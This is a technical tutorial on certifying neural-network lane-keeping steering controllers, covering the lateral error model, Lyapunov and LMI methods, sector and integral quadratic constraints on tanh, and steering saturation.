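# Verifying neural steering controllers for lane keeping under steering saturation and uncertain steering response

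## What has to be proved about a learned steering controller

Lane keeping means automatically steering a road vehicle so that it stays in its lane. Carmakers and university groups have worked on it for decades. In *Lateral Vehicle Dynamics*, Rajamani (2012) describes systems that located the car using magnets in the road, cameras or satellite positioning. He also reports that lane departures account for more than 39% of crash deaths in the United States.

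These systems work by feedback. Many times a second, sensors measure the car's distance from the line it should follow and the angle between its heading and the lane. A controller turns those errors into an angle for the front wheels, the car moves, and the sensors measure again. Feedback corrects unpredicted disturbances, such as a gust or a rut. But if the controller reacts too strongly, the car overshoots the line, the controller reacts to the overshoot, and the car may swing wider each time. A single steering command is therefore little evidence of whether a controller works.

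Traditionally the controller is a short formula that sets a fixed amount of steering per metre of offset and per degree of heading error, and engineers have good tools for analysing such formulas. A neural network is harder to analyse. It multiplies the measured errors by a matrix of learned weights, passes each result through a nonlinear activation function (often the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, which flattens out towards plus and minus one), and repeats this layer by layer until it produces a single steering angle. A network trained to turn lane errors into a front-wheel angle is called a steering policy. In *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, Yin, Seiler and Arcak (2020) trained and analysed a steering policy with two layers of 32 tanh units each, roughly 1,200 weights in all. They published the vehicle's parameters and their code,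 so theirs is a good example to follow in detail.

### How a network comes to steer

Yin and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in a simulated environment and receives a numerical reward. Their method, policy gradient, draws each steering command at random from a bell curve centred on the network's output, then adjusts the network's weights to make well-rewarded commands more likely. After training, the controller skips the random draw and uses the network's output as the steering command.

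The other common method is imitation learning, which records an expert's steering and fits the network to it. Yin, Seiler and colleagues (2020), in *Imitation Learning with Stability and Safety Guarantees*, point out that this needs far fewer samples than reinforcement learning and suits tasks where nobody can write down a reward or where trial and error is dangerous. Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Aware Imitation Learning from Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Vehicle Lateral Control*, used as the expert an optimisation program that plans several steps ahead and takes a lot of computation to run on board. In *NeuroDOB* (2025), the network supplies only a correction, which the car adds to a conventional controller's command. The network is trained to match the difference between that command and what a stand-in driver did.

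When a network imitates an expert, each small mismatch in steering shifts the car slightly, and these shifts accumulate until the network is steering from states for which it has no examples. In tests with a small model vehicle, Vu and colleagues found that the policy that imitated the expert most closely did not follow the path best. It matched the expert's steering to within 1.82 degrees on average but strayed 4.7 cm from the path (root mean square), while a policy that matched the steering less closely strayed 3.9 cm.

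Neither kind of training guarantees that the car will return to its line. A controller can achieve a high average reward or a small average error even if the car diverges from a handful of starting states. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) notes that neural controllers typically lack stability guarantees.

### What simulation leaves open

The obvious check is to simulate the trained policy from many starting states and see whether the car returns each time. This is worth doing because a single diverging run is enough to reject the policy, but even a thousand successful runs are much weaker evidence that it is stable. Yin and colleagues note that random simulation is a way to investigate stability but gives no formal guarantee.

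Four numbers describe the car's state relative to the lane, so a grid with a hundred values for each has 100 million starting states. Simulating ten seconds of driving from each, with a new command every 0.02 seconds, takes 50 billion evaluations of the network, which is a lot but probably feasible for a network this small. But the grid has gaps, and without a further argument, a successful run from one state doesn't guarantee success from the states near it. Each run also assumes one particular steering response. If the real mechanism lags or overshoots a little, in a way that isn't known exactly, there are infinitely many possible responses, and no finite set of runs can cover them all. A proof needs equations to cover every possible response and every starting state at once.

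### The lateral error model

The usual equations come from the bicycle model, which merges each axle's two wheels into one and holds the forward speed constant. Rajamani derives them in much the same steps as Vu and colleagues. The sideways forces of the two axles determine the car's sideways acceleration, and the turning moment of those forces determines how quickly its rate of turn changes. Each axle's force is proportional to its slip angle, which is the angle between the direction the wheel points and the direction it travels. The constant of proportionality is called the cornering stiffness, and the law holds only for small slip angles. A change of coordinates then replaces the car's position on the map with its errors relative to the lane.

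The result is the lateral error model. Its state $x$ has four entries: the offset $e$ in metres, the offset rate $\dot e$, the heading error $e_\theta$ in radians, and the heading error rate $\dot e_\theta$. Its inputs are the front-wheel angle $u$ in radians and the road curvature $c$, which is one over the radius of the bend. With the shorthand $C_0=C_f+C_r$, $C_1=aC_f-bC_r$ and $C_2=a^2C_f+b^2C_r$, the equations are

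$$
\dot x=\begin{pmatrix}0&1&0&0\\[2pt]0&\frac{C_0}{mU}&-\frac{C_0}{m}&\frac{C_1}{mU}\\[2pt]0&0&0&1\\[2pt]0&\frac{C_1}{I_zU}&-\frac{C_1}{I_z}&\frac{C_2}{I_zU}\end{pmatrix}x+\begin{pmatrix}0\\[2pt]-\frac{C_f}{m}\\[2pt]0\\[2pt]-\frac{aC_f}{I_z}\end{pmatrix}u+\begin{pmatrix}0\\[2pt]\frac{C_1}{m}-U^2\\[2pt]0\\[2pt]\frac{C_2}{I_z}\end{pmatrix}c .
$$

Yin and colleagues used these values:

| Quantity | Symbol | Value |
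|---|---|---|
| Forward speed | $U$ | 28 m/s (about 100 km/h) |
| Mass | $m$ | 1,670 kg |
| Yaw moment of inertia | $I_z$ | 2,100 kg·m² |
| Front axle cornering stiffness | $C_f$ | −123,200 N/rad |
| Rear axle cornering stiffness | $C_r$ | −104,200 N/rad |
| Centre of gravity to front axle | $a$ | 0.99 m |
| Centre of gravity to rear axle | $b$ | 1.70 m |
| Sampling period | | 0.02 s |

The stiffnesses are negative by convention, because tyre force opposes slip. Anyone comparing textbooks should watch for this: Rajamani uses positive stiffnesses for a single tyre, so the signs in that version differ and a factor of two appears. With the numbers put in, the model becomes

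$$
\dot x=\begin{pmatrix}0&1&0&0\\0&-4.86&136.2&1.18\\0&0&0&1\\0&0.938&-26.3&-7.17\end{pmatrix}x+\begin{pmatrix}0\\73.8\\0\\58.1\end{pmatrix}u+\begin{pmatrix}0\\-751\\0\\-201\end{pmatrix}c .
$$

The first and third rows are bookkeeping: the offset changes at the offset rate, and the heading error changes at the heading error rate.

The second row gives the car's sideways acceleration relative to the lane. The tyres slow sideways drift by about 4.9 m/s² for each metre per second of drift. A heading error accelerates the car towards the side it is pointing to, by about 2.4 m/s² per degree if the car is not yet drifting. The rate of turn adds a little, and each degree of steering adds about 1.3 m/s².

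The fourth row describes turning in the same way. The heading error has a negative coefficient because the rear axle, which is further from the centre of gravity than the front axle, acts like the tail fin of a dart and swings the nose back towards the direction of travel. The −7.17 coefficient damps rotation, and one degree of steering changes the rate of turn by about 58 degrees per second each second. The last column gives the effect of the road's curvature. On a bend of 200 m radius, the lane curves away from a car that drives straight on, which appears in the model as −3.8 m/s² of sideways acceleration and −1.0 rad/s² of angular acceleration.

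The first column of the big matrix matters most for the proof. It is all zeros, so the offset does not affect the rate of change of any state variable. Tyres respond to slip, and a car running parallel to its lane but one metre too far left has no slip, so with its wheels straight it stays there indefinitely. The same holds in the step-by-step version of the model, which advances the state by 0.02 seconds at a time. There the first column is a one followed by three zeros, so the offset carries over in full at each step.

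The car does not correct its heading on its own either. Suppose it points one degree away from the lane and travels in the direction it points, so that it drifts sideways at 28 m/s times one degree in radians, or 0.49 m/s. The terms in the second row then cancel (28 × 4.86 ≈ 136.2), as do those in the fourth, and the car drives straight out of the lane. The matrix has eigenvalues 0, 0 and −6.0 ± 4.9i. The tyres damp a jolt within a fraction of a second but do nothing to bring the car back, so the steering policy has to do all of that.

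In the 2020 paper, $e$ is best read as the distance from whatever line the car should follow, normally the lane centre. Yin and colleagues define it as the perpendicular distance to the lane edge, but their controller drives $e$ to zero, which would leave the car's centre of gravity on the edge marking. Their wording may come from the earlier study that supplied their equations, which dealt with unintended road departure, where distance to the edge is the natural quantity. Rajamani measures the offset from the centre line of the lane. The equations are identical for every line parallel to the lane, again because of the zero column, so the choice of line matters only when working out how much room the car has on either side.

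### Stability and the region of attraction

An equilibrium is a state that the loop never leaves once it is there. For a steering policy $\pi$ and the sampled model with matrices $A$ and $B$, an equilibrium $x_*$ satisfies $x_*=Ax_*+Bu_*$, where $u_*=\pi(x_*)$. On a straight road, the equilibrium of interest is zero error with zero steering, so the network must output exactly zero when all its inputs are zero. In the imitation-learning paper, Yin and colleagues ensure this by removing the network's biases, the constants added before each activation function, but concede that this arguably underuses the network.

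The proof must show that the equilibrium is asymptotically stable, which means that a state that starts close to it stays close and eventually converges to it. A ball can be in equilibrium at the bottom of a bowl, on top of a hill or anywhere on a flat table, but it returns after a push only in the bowl. A car with its wheels held straight is like the ball on the table, because it does not return to its original path after a push.

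The region of attraction is the set of all starting states from which the system converges to the equilibrium. *Underactuated Robotics* (Tedrake, 2024) gives the one-variable example $\dot x=-x+x^3$. At $x=0.9$ the rate of change is −0.17, so $x$ shrinks towards zero, while at $x=1.1$ the rate is +0.23, so $x$ grows without bound. The region of attraction is everything strictly between −1 and 1. A linear analysis at the origin would show that the system is stable there but would not reveal these limits.

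Tedrake then makes the example uncertain by writing $\dot x=-x+\alpha x^3$, with $\alpha$ anywhere between 3/4 and 3/2. Starting from 0.9 is now unsafe, because $\dot x$ is +0.19 there when $\alpha=3/2$. Only starting points with $|x|$ below $\sqrt{2/3}$, about 0.82, converge for every permitted $\alpha$. This smaller set is called the robust region of attraction, and it is the relevant kind of set for a car with an uncertain steering response.

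For a loop with four states and a neural network, the true region of attraction can have an awkward shape, so engineers use a simpler set that provably lies inside it. *Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (2025) describes local stability and an inner estimate of the region as common requirements in practical applications. For the steering policy, the inner set is an ellipsoid, called the certified region. The car can still swing wide while converging, so the size of the swing must be checked separately against the lane's width.

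### From motion to inequalities

Nobody can write down a formula for the car's path under a neural policy. Lyapunov's method, which dates from the 1890s, does not need one. It requires a function $V$ of the state, called a Lyapunov function, that is zero at the equilibrium, positive everywhere else, and decreases at every step. The standard example is the energy of a pendulum with friction. The pendulum's motion is complicated, but its energy only decreases, so it must come to rest. According to course notes from Caltech, the method turns a problem about trajectories into one about checking inequalities, but does not show how to find $V$.

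In Tedrake's example, $V=\tfrac12x^2$ works. Its rate of change is $-x^2+x^4$, which is negative exactly for nonzero $x$ between −1 and 1. For the car, the candidate is a quadratic function $V(x)=x^\top Px$, where $P$ is a symmetric four-by-four matrix with ten free entries. The set where $V\le1$ is an ellipsoid. If $V$ falls at every step inside the ellipsoid, a state that starts there stays there, because leaving would require $V$ to rise above 1.

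Sampled systems need an extra precaution because the state moves in jumps and could jump over the boundary of the region where $V$ has been verified to decrease. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) computes the smallest value of $V$ among all points outside this region that the state could reach from inside it in one step. For any $c$ below that value, the set where $V < c$ is safe, because each step lowers $V$ and so cannot take the state to a point outside the region, where $V$ would be higher.

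That leaves the network, whose formula is far too tangled to put into an inequality directly. The way out is to replace each troublesome curve by a bound that the curve certainly obeys. A function $\varphi$ satisfies a sector bound with slopes $\alpha$ and $\beta$ if its graph lies between the straight lines $\alpha\nu$ and $\beta\nu$, or in symbols

$$(\varphi(\nu)-\alpha\nu)(\beta\nu-\varphi(\nu))\ge 0 .$$

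A sector bound confines an activation function's curve to the bow-tie-shaped region between two lines through the origin. The tanh curve, for instance, lies between the lines of slope 0 and 1, and if its input stays between −1 and 1, the lower slope can rise to 0.76. The bound loses information because many other curves fit in the same region, but a proof that holds for every curve in the region also holds for tanh.

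Expanding the product gives only squares and products of the input $\nu$ and the output $w=\varphi(\nu)$, so the inequality is called a quadratic constraint. For slopes 0 and 1, the constraint is $w(\nu-w)\ge0$. With $\nu=1$, an output of $w=0.76$ satisfies it and $w=1.2$ violates it.

A toy version of the car shows how the pieces combine. Keep only the offset, one number $x$, and let the steering remove an amount $w$ at each step, so that the next offset is $x-w$. All that is known about the steering law is a sector bound with slopes 0.5 and 1: it removes at least half of the offset and at most all of it. Take $V=px^2$ with $p$ positive but undecided. In one step $V$ changes by $p(w^2-2xw)$, and the task is to show that this is negative for every pair $(x,w)$ that the sector bound allows. Choose a non-negative number $\lambda$, a multiplier, and ask for more:

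$$p(w^2-2xw)+\lambda(w-0.5x)(x-w)<0\quad\text{for all }(x,w)\neq(0,0).$$

The sector bound makes the second term zero or positive for any pair that can occur. If the sum is negative anyway, the first term must be negative by itself, and $V$ falls. Written as a matrix the condition is

$$\begin{pmatrix}-0.5\lambda&0.75\lambda-p\\0.75\lambda-p&p-\lambda\end{pmatrix}\prec0,$$

where the symbol means negative definite: the quadratic expression built from the matrix is below zero for every nonzero $(x,w)$. The entries depend linearly on the unknowns $p$ and $\lambda$, so this is a linear matrix inequality, or LMI. Setting $p=1$ and $\lambda=4/3$ turns the matrix into one with −2/3 and −1/3 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. That completes the proof for every steering law in the sector, including laws that nobody has written down.

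If the lower slope is 0 instead of 0.5, the top-left entry becomes zero and no choice of $p$ and $\lambda$ can make the matrix negative definite. No proof is possible in this case because a lower slope of 0 admits a steering law that does nothing, which leaves any offset uncorrected. The same is true for the real car because its lateral error model has a zero column, so any bound on the policy loose enough to include zero steering rules out a proof.

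The full problem has the same form but more unknowns. It has ten entries of $P$ and one multiplier for each of the 64 activation functions, and the steering limit and uncertain steering response add more. LMIs of this size are routine to solve. The solutions of an LMI form a convex set, meaning that any weighted average of two solutions is also a solution. Solvers use this property to find a solution efficiently or determine that none exists.

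### The claim to certify

With these definitions the statement that Yin and colleagues set out to prove fits in a few lines. Every 0.02 seconds the policy computes a command $\pi(x)$. Steering saturation cuts the command off at plus or minus $\pi/6$ radians, or 30 degrees, to give $u_{\text{sat}}$. The steering mechanism then adds an error of its own, so that the wheels take the angle $u_{\text{sat}}+\Delta(u_{\text{sat}})$. The claim is that, with the road straight,

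$$x(0)\in\{x: x^\top P_x x\le1\}\;\Longrightarrow\;x(k)\to0\quad\text{for every permitted }\Delta,$$

where $P_x$ is the part of the Lyapunov matrix that belongs to the four car states.

The starting states are exactly those in the ellipsoid. The solver searches for the $P_x$ that gives the largest ellipsoid the inequalities allow. The error $\Delta$ can be any stable linear time-invariant system that starts from rest and whose gain is at most 0.1 at every frequency, so a steady sinusoidal steering input produces an error with at most a tenth of its amplitude. This allows for lags and resonances inside the mechanism, as long as they stay within that limit. The same ellipsoid must work for every such $\Delta$, because the driver does not know which $\Delta$ the car has.

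During training, Yin and colleagues drew a new curvature at every time step from the range −1/200 to 1/200 per metre, so the training included bends as tight as 200 m in radius. The analysis fixes the curvature at zero, so its claim covers only straight roads. It also fixes speed, mass and tyre stiffness at the values in the table.

Yin and colleagues found a suitable ellipsoid for this claim. If the solver had found none, the policy might still have been good, because each bound allows functions and steering mechanisms worse than the real ones, and a single bad one is enough to block the proof.

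## Bounding the neural network's activation functions

The only nonlinear parts of the steering policy are its 64 tanh functions. Everything between them is multiplication by fixed weights, which an LMI can represent exactly. So the analysis first separates the tanh functions from the weights, then bounds only the tanh functions.

### Splitting the policy

Let $v^1$ be the 32 numbers that enter the first layer's tanh functions and $w^1$ the 32 numbers that come out, and let $v^2$ and $w^2$ be the same for the second layer. Without biases, the policy is

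$$v^1=W^1x,\quad w^1=\tanh(v^1),\quad v^2=W^2w^1,\quad w^2=\tanh(v^2),\quad u=W^3w^2 .$$

The three linear equations fit into one:

$$\begin{pmatrix}u\\v^1\\v^2\end{pmatrix}=N\begin{pmatrix}x\\w^1\\w^2\end{pmatrix},\qquad N=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&W^3\\W^1&0&0\\0&W^2&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The constant matrix $N$ has 65 rows and 68 columns. The 1,184 weights fill about a quarter of it, and the other entries are zero. Biases would add one more column. The rest of the network is 64 copies of the same activation function, each with one input and one output. So far, this represents the original policy exactly. Shah and Cortés (2025), in *Controller Design for Bilinear Neural Feedback Loops*, use the same split for networks that describe the system instead of controlling it. They point out that the pattern of zeros guarantees a unique solution, because $x$ determines $v^1$, which determines $w^1$, and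 so on up to $u$.

### The local sector of tanh

If a curve lies in a sector with slopes $\alpha$ and $\beta$, its output is its input times some gain between $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and that gain may differ at every time step. Pauli, Gramlich and colleagues (2021), in *Linear systems with neural network nonlinearities*, write the bound this way. The policy then looks like a linear controller with 64 unknown gains inside it:

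$$u=W^3D_2W^2D_1W^1x,$$

where the diagonal matrices $D_1$ and $D_2$ hold the gains.

*Aperiodic-sampled neural network controllers with closed-loop stability verifications (extended version)* (2025) describes global sectors, which hold for every input, as too conservative for a precise stability analysis. For this car, the global sector of tanh is useless whatever the weights, because its lower slope of 0 allows all 64 gains to be zero, which would mean zero steering.

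A local sector does better because it applies only while the input stays between $-\bar v$ and $\bar v$. For positive inputs tanh bends downwards, so a straight line from the origin to a point on the curve gets shallower as the point moves outwards. The steepest such line has slope 1, at the origin, and the shallowest ends at $\bar v$. Negative inputs mirror positive ones. Hence

$$\alpha=\frac{\tanh(\bar v)}{\bar v},\qquad \beta=1 .$$

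At $\bar v=0.6$ the lower slope is $0.537/0.6$, or about 0.90, so the unknown gain can vary by only a tenth. The lower slope falls to $0.885/1.4$, or about 0.63, at $\bar v=1.4$ and to 0.33 at $\bar v=3$. If the interval is not symmetric about zero, the endpoint further from zero sets the lower slope.

The upper slope can also drop below 1, but only if the input interval excludes zero. *Delay Independent Safe Control with Neural Networks* (2025) gives the slopes for such intervals. For inputs between 0.5 and 1.1, the lower and upper slopes are 0.73 and 0.92. These tighter bounds do not help on a straight road, where the equilibrium puts zero inside every interval.

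With a multiplier $\lambda_i$ for each tanh function, the 64 quadratic constraints add up to

$$\sum_{i=1}^{64}\lambda_i\,(w_i-\alpha_iv_i)(v_i-w_i)\ge0 .$$

### Sectors around a non-zero point

Biases can move the equilibrium away from zero, and so can a bend, where the car needs a steady steering angle. Each tanh input then settles at some value $v_*$, and the two lines of the sector have to cross at the point $(v_*,\tanh v_*)$. Yin and colleagues call this an offset local sector. For inputs between $\underline v$ and $\bar v$, the lower slope is

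$$\alpha=\min\left(\frac{\tanh\bar v-\tanh v_*}{\bar v-v_*},\ \frac{\tanh v_*-\tanh\underline v}{v_*-\underline v}\right),$$

and 1 is always a valid upper slope.

If $v_*=0.5$ and the input can move 0.6 either way, it ranges from −0.1 to 1.1. The chord to the upper end has slope $(0.800-0.462)/0.6=0.56$ and the chord to the lower end has slope 0.94, so $\alpha=0.56$, and in this case 0.94 works as the upper slope. The same range around zero gave a sector from 0.90 to 1, which is between three and four times narrower. Other things being equal, it is therefore harder to certify a policy around an equilibrium where its tanh functions operate nearer their flat parts.

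The sectors also depend on where the equilibrium is. Pauli, Köhler and colleagues (2020), in *Offset-free setpoint tracking using neural network controllers*, study loops that follow an adjustable target. A new target generally means computing new sectors and checking the LMIs again, unless the network receives only the tracking error, because its tanh inputs then settle at the same values for every target.

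### Interval bound propagation

The local sectors need an interval for every tanh input, 64 in all. Interval bound propagation obtains them from one choice, a bound $\delta$ on the inputs to the first layer. The steps are:

1. Assume that every entry of $v^1$ lies between $-\delta$ and $\delta$.
2. Because tanh always rises, every entry of $w^1$ lies between $-\tanh\delta$ and $\tanh\delta$.
3. Each entry of $v^2$ is a weighted sum of the entries of $w^1$. Its largest possible size is the sum of the absolute weights in that row of $W^2$, times $\tanh\delta$.
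4. Apply tanh to those limits to get the limits on $w^2$.
5. Multiply the limits on $w^2$ by the absolute weights in $W^3$ and add them up. The result is the command bound $\bar u$, a limit on the size of the steering command.

With biases, the intervals need not be centred on zero. If the outputs of one layer lie in intervals with midpoints $c_j$ and half-widths $r_j$, the input to a neuron in the next layer with weights $y_j$ and bias $b$ lies between $\sum_j y_jc_j+b-\sum_j|y_j|r_j$ and $\sum_j y_jc_j+b+\sum_j|y_j|r_j$.

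A made-up network with two neurons in each layer is small enough to do by hand. Its inputs are the offset in metres and the heading error in radians, and its weights are

$$W^1=\begin{pmatrix}0.3&2\\0.1&-1\end{pmatrix},\quad W^2=\begin{pmatrix}0.8&-0.5\\0.4&0.6\end{pmatrix},\quad W^3=\begin{pmatrix}-0.5&-0.3\end{pmatrix}.$$

With $\delta=0.6$, the first layer's outputs stay within ±0.537. The first neuron of the second layer then has an input of at most $(0.8+0.5)\times0.537=0.698$, and the second neuron at most $(0.4+0.6)\times0.537=0.537$. Their outputs stay within ±0.603 and ±0.491, so the command bound is $0.5\times0.603+0.3\times0.491=0.449$ radians. The table repeats the calculation for $\delta=1.4$.

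| | $\delta=0.6$ | $\delta=1.4$ |
|---|---|---|
| Lower slope, first layer | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| Input limit, second layer, neuron 1 | 0.698 | 1.151 |
| Input limit, second layer, neuron 2 | 0.537 | 0.885 |
| Lower slope, second layer, neuron 1 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Lower slope, second layer, neuron 2 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| Command bound | 25.7° | 35.6° |
| Largest command actually possible | 15.6° | 23.3° |

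The last two rows differ because the method treats each neuron separately. The first neuron of the second layer reaches its limit when the outputs of the first layer have opposite signs, and the second neuron when they have the same sign. These conditions cannot both hold at once, but the command bound adds the two limits anyway. At $\delta=1.4$, the real command never reaches the 30 degrees at which the steering saturates, but the command bound exceeds 30 degrees, so the proof has to allow for saturation that never occurs.

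Passing more information than intervals from layer to layer can tighten the bounds. *Local Stability and Region of Attraction Analysis for Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2025) carries sector bounds through the weights, so the limits on each neuron shrink in proportion to the network's input. However, that paper deals with systems under positivity constraints, and lane errors can be positive or negative. Intervals are still used for tanh controllers. For example, *Stability-Certified Imitation Learning for Boundary Control of Reaction--Diffusion PDEs* (2026) propagates them through the network and then computes the local sectors using the procedure of Yin and colleagues.

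### Choosing the first interval

So far the bound $\delta$ is only an assumption, and the proof must show that it holds. All 32 entries of $W^1x$ must stay between $-\delta$ and $\delta$, which confines the car's state to a region with flat sides. The certified region must fit inside this region, because the sector bounds may not hold outside it.

Raising $\delta$ from 0.6 to 1.4 stretches the flat-sided region by a factor of 2.3 in every direction, so its four-dimensional volume grows about 30-fold. But it loosens the sectors of all 64 tanh functions, so the LMIs must hold for a much larger family of controllers. Beyond some value of $\delta$, the LMIs have no solution. Using sectors alone, Yin and colleagues found that this limit is 0.67 for the lane-keeping policy, where the lower slope in the first layer is still 0.87.

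No formula gives the best $\delta$. Yin and colleagues suggest using the same $\delta$ for every neuron in the first layer, solving the LMIs for a range of values, and keeping the value that gives the largest ellipsoid. A separate bound for each neuron might do better, but it would require searching over 32 numbers instead of one.

### Linking successive time steps

A sector bound doesn't capture the fact that tanh always gives the same output for the same input. If a tanh input is 0.6 at two successive steps, the local sector allows an output of 0.537 at the first step and 0.6 at the second, although no single function could produce both. A proof based on sectors therefore has to cover controllers whose gains change from step to step, and such changes can destabilise a loop that is stable for each fixed gain.

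Slope restrictions supply some of the missing information. A function is slope-restricted between $m$ and $L$ if the line through any two points on its graph has a slope in that range, whereas a sector only restricts lines through one fixed point. *Certifying Incremental Quadratic Constraints for Neural Networks via Convex Optimization* (Hashemi, Ruths and Fazlyab, 2020) shows that $m$ and $L$ are the function's smallest and largest derivatives on the interval. For tanh between $-\bar v$ and $\bar v$, this gives $L=1$ and $m=1-\tanh^2\bar v$, so $m$ is 0.71 at $\bar v=0.6$ and 0.22 at $\bar v=1.4$.

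To use this in a stability proof, Yin and colleagues add the off-by-one constraint, which compares each tanh function with itself one step earlier. With $L=1$ it reads

$$\sum_{k=0}^{K}(w_k-mv_k)\bigl[(v_k-w_k)-(v_{k-1}-w_{k-1})\bigr]\ge0\quad\text{for every }K,$$

where the subscript counts time steps and the values before the start are zero.

To see why this holds, let $g=v-w$ and $h=w-mv$. Both rise as $v$ rises, so $h$ is a rising function of $g$. Let $F(g)$ be the area under its graph from zero to $g$. When $g$ moves from $g_{k-1}$ to $g_k$, the product $h_k(g_k-g_{k-1})$ is at least the change in area, $F(g_k)-F(g_{k-1})$. When these changes are added up, everything cancels except the final area, which is never negative, so the sum of the products is never negative either.

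Individual terms of the sum can be negative. A constraint like this on a sum over time is an integral quadratic constraint (IQC). It is a hard IQC because the sum is non-negative at every finite time. In the flickering example, with $m=0.71$, the first step contributes about $0.110\times0.063=0.007$. If the output then jumps to 0.6, the second step contributes $0.173\times(-0.063)=-0.011$. The total is negative, so the constraint excludes the jump. With the true tanh, the output stays at 0.537, so the second term is zero and the total stays positive.

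To form the difference, the analysis has to store the previous value of $v-w$ for every neuron, which adds 64 states to the car's four. The Lyapunov matrix grows from 4 by 4, with 10 free entries, to 68 by 68, with 2,346, before counting any states that the steering uncertainty needs. The added states exist only in the proof, so the car's computer doesn't have to run anything extra. With them, Yin and colleagues could raise $\delta$ to 1.4 before the LMIs failed.

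### Longer memory and curved bounds

The off-by-one constraint belongs to a larger family that Zames and Falb published in 1968, whose members can include several past steps. Pauli, Gramlich and colleagues apply this family to neural networks. In their version, including $\ell$ past steps adds $2\ell$ states per neuron, so even one step adds 128 states for the steering policy's 64 neurons. The simplest constraints compare each neuron only with itself, up to one step either way, and need 192 multipliers for 64 neurons. If the network has no biases, every neuron applies the same curve, so the constraints can also compare different neurons, which raises the number of multipliers to 12,288.

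Pauli, Köhler and colleagues report that an earlier paper claimed too wide a class of multipliers for comparing neurons whose activation functions are slope-restricted, and that a counterexample disproved the claim.

*Integral Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU* (Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives some indication of how much memory is worth using. It computes an upper limit on how strongly a small loop containing two activation functions amplifies disturbances, where lower is better. When the calculation used only the fact that slopes lie between 0 and 1, which is true of tanh, the limit was 14.22 with no memory, 1.79 with one past step and 1.70 with two. A third step brought no further gain, so nearly all the benefit came from the first.

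The main contribution of Vahedi Noori and colleagues is a stronger set of constraints for ReLU, an activation function that outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive inputs unchanged. For ReLU, the limit fell from 4.02 with no memory to 1.14 with three steps of memory. These constraints rely on the exact shape of ReLU, so they don't apply to a tanh policy. This may be a reason to consider ReLU if the policy has not been trained yet.

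A different refinement replaces the straight lines of the sector with curves. Junnarkar, Seiler and Arcak (2026), in *Polynomial Constraints for Robustness Analysis of Nonlinear Systems*, observe that a sector describes the flattening of tanh poorly. One of their alternatives is

$$(v-w-w^3)\left(w+\tfrac16w^3-v\right)\ge0,$$

which tanh satisfies for inputs up to at least 1.7. At an input of 0.6, the sector for the interval ±1.4 accepts any output from 0.38 to 0.60. The polynomial constraint accepts only 0.49 to 0.57, around the true value of 0.54.

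In a test on a system with three states and one tanh function, polynomial constraints of this general kind enlarged the certified region by a factor of 3.38, while computing time rose only from 265 to 309 seconds. An ordinary LMI cannot handle terms such as $w^3$, so the method needs sum-of-squares programming, which proves that a polynomial is non-negative by writing it as a sum of squares. Junnarkar and colleagues note that the computation required grows combinatorially with the number of states. The 64 activation outputs would also count as variables, making 68 with the four car states, and a standard program of degree six, as in that test, would need a matrix with 57,155 rows. For now, curved bounds suit a loop with one or two difficult functions much better than a whole network.

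## Modelling the steering limit as a sector-bounded term

Steering saturation, with its limit of $u_{\max}=\pi/6$ radians or 30 degrees, turns the network's command $u$ into

$$\operatorname{sat}(u)=\operatorname{sign}(u)\,\min(|u|,\,u_{\max}).$$

Like tanh, saturation has one input and one output and flattens for large inputs, so it can have a sector bound too.

### The local sector of saturation

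The ratio of output to input is 1 for commands up to the limit. Beyond it the ratio is $u_{\max}/|u|$, which shrinks as the command grows. If no command exceeds the command bound $\bar u$, which comes from interval bound propagation, the ratio is smallest at $\bar u$. Hence

$$\alpha=\frac{u_{\max}}{\bar u},\qquad \beta=1 .$$

With a command bound of 40 degrees, the sector runs from 0.75 to 1, so the proof treats the limit as an unknown loss of up to a quarter of the steering. Yin and colleagues use this sector, but the idea is much older. In *Piecewise Quadratic Estimates of Domains of Attraction for Linear Systems with Saturation*, Johansson (2002) traces it to papers from 1967 and 1968.

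In the LMIs, saturation becomes a 65th nonlinear function next to the 64 tanh functions. Its input is the policy's output $u$, its output $u_{\text{sat}}$ drives the car, and it adds one multiplier $\lambda_s\ge0$ with the constraint

$$\lambda_s\,(u_{\text{sat}}-\alpha u)(u-u_{\text{sat}})\ge0 .$$

The slope of saturation is always 0 or 1, so the off-by-one constraint holds for it as well, with $m=0$.

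If the command bound is below 30 degrees, saturation never acts. Both slopes are then 1, and the constraint reduces to $-(u_{\text{sat}}-u)^2\ge0$, which holds only when $u_{\text{sat}}=u$, so the analyst can delete saturation from the problem. The command bound of the made-up two-neuron network from the previous section can fall on either side of 30 degrees, depending on $\delta$. At $\delta=0.6$ the bound is 25.7 degrees, and saturation can be deleted. At $\delta=1.4$ it is 35.6 degrees, so $\alpha=0.84$ and the proof must hold despite a 16% loss of steering.

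For the car, Yin and colleagues report the steering limit but not the command bound. (They give the formula for $\alpha$ in another example, a pendulum whose motor can deliver at most 0.7 Nm.) It is therefore unclear whether saturation affected the car's certificate. If the command bound at $\delta=0.6$ was below 30 degrees, the steering never saturates in the loop they certified. If it was above, the looser sector may have shrunk the certified region, and the published figures don't show by how much. The training setup doesn't resolve this either, because the simulation cut off the network's commands at 30 degrees before they reached the car. A command of 50 degrees therefore had the same effect as a command of 30.

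Anyone with the trained weights can find the command bound in one pass through the network. Increasing $\delta$ from 0.6 to 1.4 raises the first layer's output limits by a factor of 1.65, and because tanh bends downwards, the command bound cannot grow by more than that factor. A command bound below 18.2 degrees at $\delta=0.6$ would therefore rule out saturation at $\delta=1.4$ too.

### Why the global sector fails

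The analysis needs the command bound $\bar u$. As $\bar u$ grows, the lower slope of the sector tends to 0, so a sector that holds for commands of any size has slopes 0 and 1. Like the global sector of tanh, this sector admits zero steering, under which an offset never decays, so the LMIs have no solution.

*Regional stability conditions for recurrent neural network-based control systems* (La Bella, Farina and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this. Its LMI for the global sector has a solution only if the system is stable with the saturating term removed, and only if one quadratic Lyapunov function works both with and without that term. The lateral error model does not meet these conditions because its step-by-step matrix has an eigenvalue of exactly 1.

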